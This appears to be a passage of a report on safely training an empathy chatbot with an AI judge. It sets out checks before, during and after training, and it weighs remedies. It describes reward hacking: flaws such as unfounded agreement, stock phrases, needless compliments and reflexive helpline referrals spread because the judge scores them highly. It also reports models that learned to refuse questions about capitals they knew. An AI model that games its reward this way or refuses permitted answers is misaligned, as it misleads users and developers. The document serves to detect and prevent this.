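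Neither study tested empathy. Most empathy judges give graded scores instead of accepting or rejecting a reply, so the product needs adapting. One option, which neither study tested, is to replace the acceptance rate with how many points higher the flawed replies score than the average reply to the same message. If over-agreement scores 0.3 points above average and the stock phrase 0.8, the products for 256 replies are 77 × 0.3 ≈ 23 and 5 × 0.8 = 4.

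Graded scores may also let a flaw spread in smaller steps. In the maths study, a reply counted only if it consisted mainly of one flaw. An empathic reply can be mostly good and still gain 0.2 points from an unnecessary compliment, and training may then lead the model to add that compliment to every reply.

A more basic difference between the capitals experiment and empathy training is that "I don't know" always earned 0.5 in the capitals experiment. GRPO compares replies to the same message, so an error that shifts every score equally has no effect. In empathy training, the judge's errors therefore do harm only when they place worse replies above better ones in the same group. For example, if the judge scores cheerful reassurance above an acknowledgement of someone's anger, the model could learn to reassure anyone who is angry.

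A chatbot that can refer people elsewhere is closer to the original experiment. Suppose the judge scores every helpline referral 3 but scores most direct replies to bereaved people 2, even good ones. Training would then favour referring anyone who mentions a death to a helpline.

Yue and Vance tried to extend their work to open-ended requests, but the judges' rejections of harmless replies didn't concentrate in particular categories. They therefore trained no model, and whether their findings extend to such requests is still unknown. Lyu and colleagues used one small model and planted the flaws themselves. These results are good reasons to check an empathy judge for similar problems, but the percentages may be very different.

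### Before training

The developer should start with messages sorted by situation, such as bereavement, illness, quarrels, guilt and anger. The model to be trained writes several replies to each message. Human raters then choose the better of two replies to the same message, and the developer checks how often the judge makes the same choice in each kind of situation.

Suppose the judge agrees with people on 75% of pairs overall but on only 40% of those about quarrels. Training on its scores would probably make the model's replies to people in quarrels worse, even though the overall figure looks acceptable. Testing 100 pairs for each kind of situation would measure each agreement rate to within about 10 percentage points. Ten kinds would need 1,000 comparisons, or 25 hours of work, which would cost $300 with crowd raters or $7,500 with clinicians at the rates used earlier. This estimate assumes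 one rater per pair, but close pairs need more.

Broad categories can hide a problem. When Yue and Vance sorted Llama's training questions into ten kinds, the judges rejected 18% of the right answers about capitals, the smallest share for any kind. Most of those questions were about familiar countries, so the category looked safe even though the judges rejected most of the answers about former states. A developer should therefore also read the pairs on which the judge and the raters disagree, and look for shared features that aren't on the list of situations.

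The developer can use the same replies to estimate which flaw will spread first. The paired tests described earlier show which changes raise the judge's score without improving the reply, and the developer can then count how often those changes appear in the model's replies. Lyu and colleagues sampled 16 replies to each of 250 problems, which was enough to find every flaw that could spread. An AI model can do most of the labelling if trained raters check a sample of the labels.

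### During training

The developer should save a version of the model every 10 or 20 steps and have each version reply to the same set of messages, kept out of training. An AI judge that plays no part in training can score every version, and people can score some of them without knowing which version wrote which reply. These checks have to start early, because in six additional runs by Lyu and colleagues, with far fewer planted flaws, the first flaw took hold between steps 40 and 60 out of 300.

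If human scores have a standard deviation of 1, 200 ratings per version are enough to estimate the difference between two versions to within about 0.20. The judge not used in training is cheaper than human raters and can pick up sudden changes, but it can't replace them because it may share the training judge's errors, as the five judges did in the capitals experiment.

The developer should pause training if any of these signs appears:

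- The training judge's average rises at two checks in a row while the human average stays flat or falls.
- The training judge's scores rise much faster than the unused judge's.
- The share of replies with the same opening, unfounded agreement or near-maximum length rises by at least 5 percentage points and stays there at the next check.
- Human scores fall for one kind of situation, even if the overall average is still rising.
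- Nearly all replies to a message get the same top score. GRPO often divides by the spread of the scores, so tiny differences can then have a large effect on training.

A flat human average could be due to chance, so the developer should first collect more ratings. If they confirm the problem, the developer should return to the saved version with the highest human scores and confirm its lead with a fresh sample of ratings.

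### After training

The final comparison should use new messages, since a model may have memorised what the judge rewarded on the old ones. Raters should see replies from the original and trained models in random order, without knowing which is which, and the developer should report the results separately for each kind of situation.

The overall average isn't enough. If human scores rose by 0.3 points for 95% of messages and fell by 1 point for the other 5%, such as those from people who feel guilty about something they did, the average would still rise by 0.235 points.

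This comparison is necessary even where the judge did well before training. Yue and Vance ranked ten kinds of question by how often the strict judges rejected correct answers in training, and this ranking correlated at 0.65 with Llama's later refusals. At the lenient setting, the correlation was only 0.14.

### How well the remedies work

The evidence for adding more judges is weak. Yue and Vance cite earlier studies in which groups of reward models reduced but did not remove over-optimisation, partly because the models shared errors. Their own majority vote lost most of the former-state capitals. A more lenient vote rejected only two to four of the twelve training answers, so it might have done better, but they didn't train a model with it.

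There is more evidence for using a better judge. Models trained with Sonnet 5.5 as the judge never refused to name a capital they had known. But this result may not carry over to empathy, because factual questions have right answers that a stronger model is more likely to know. In Kiuchi and colleagues' study, recent models still overrated some of the weaker counselling sessions. A stronger empathy judge therefore has to pass the same checks as any other.

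Yue and Vance also trained models without a judge, rewarding each model for the answer that most of its own 32 attempts gave. Overall, this worked about as well as training with the answer key, and the models refused only 9% to 11% of the questions about former-state capitals. It would be a poor way to train empathy, because if a chatbot usually agrees too readily, rewarding its most common reply would reinforce the habit.

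Revising the rubric can fix a known flaw, but the model may learn another during training. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one flaw with a fixed rule. Blocking the flaw the judge accepted most often did not change which flaw took hold first. Blocking the one that had taken hold first delayed the problem by only 10 to 20 steps before a different flaw replaced it. A developer should therefore start with the flaw that has the highest product and recalculate the products after every change to the rubric.

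Rewording a judge's instructions may also have less effect than expected. When Yue and Vance told the Qwen judge to accept only answers it was certain were fully correct, its acceptance rate fell from 70% to 68% for one model's answers and from 80% to 76% for the other's. In empathy training, PERM's penalty for flattery and repetition seemed to make replies less ingratiating, but most of the evidence came from AI judges.

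Another common safeguard is to penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping training earlier, and it didn't produce better replies at any given distance from the original behaviour.

Fresh human ratings address the problem more directly, because people can score the new kinds of reply that training produces. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit of splitting training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each round. The true score would rise by

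β × d × log k

With β = 0.25 and d = 4, four rounds instead of one would add 0.25 × 4 × 1.39 = 1.39. They didn't test this, and the formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. New rounds also wouldn't remove the harm from random noise.

The number of ratings needed depends on whether the developer is training a reward model or prompting a judge. Reward models in that study were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, although newer models may need fewer. Collecting 2,000 comparisons from crowd raters would take 50 hours and cost $600. A prompted judge needs far fewer ratings, because the developer can use some to find a mistake, rewrite the instructions, and test the new prompt on ratings set aside earlier.

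The capitals experiment suggests focusing human ratings on situations where the judge picks the wrong reply. Across 750 training questions, accepting twelve answers that the grader would otherwise have rejected cut refusals from 90% to 5%. Those answers were known to be correct, but people may disagree about which reply to a grieving or angry person is better. If they do, the developer has to decide whose judgment the model should follow before correcting the judge.
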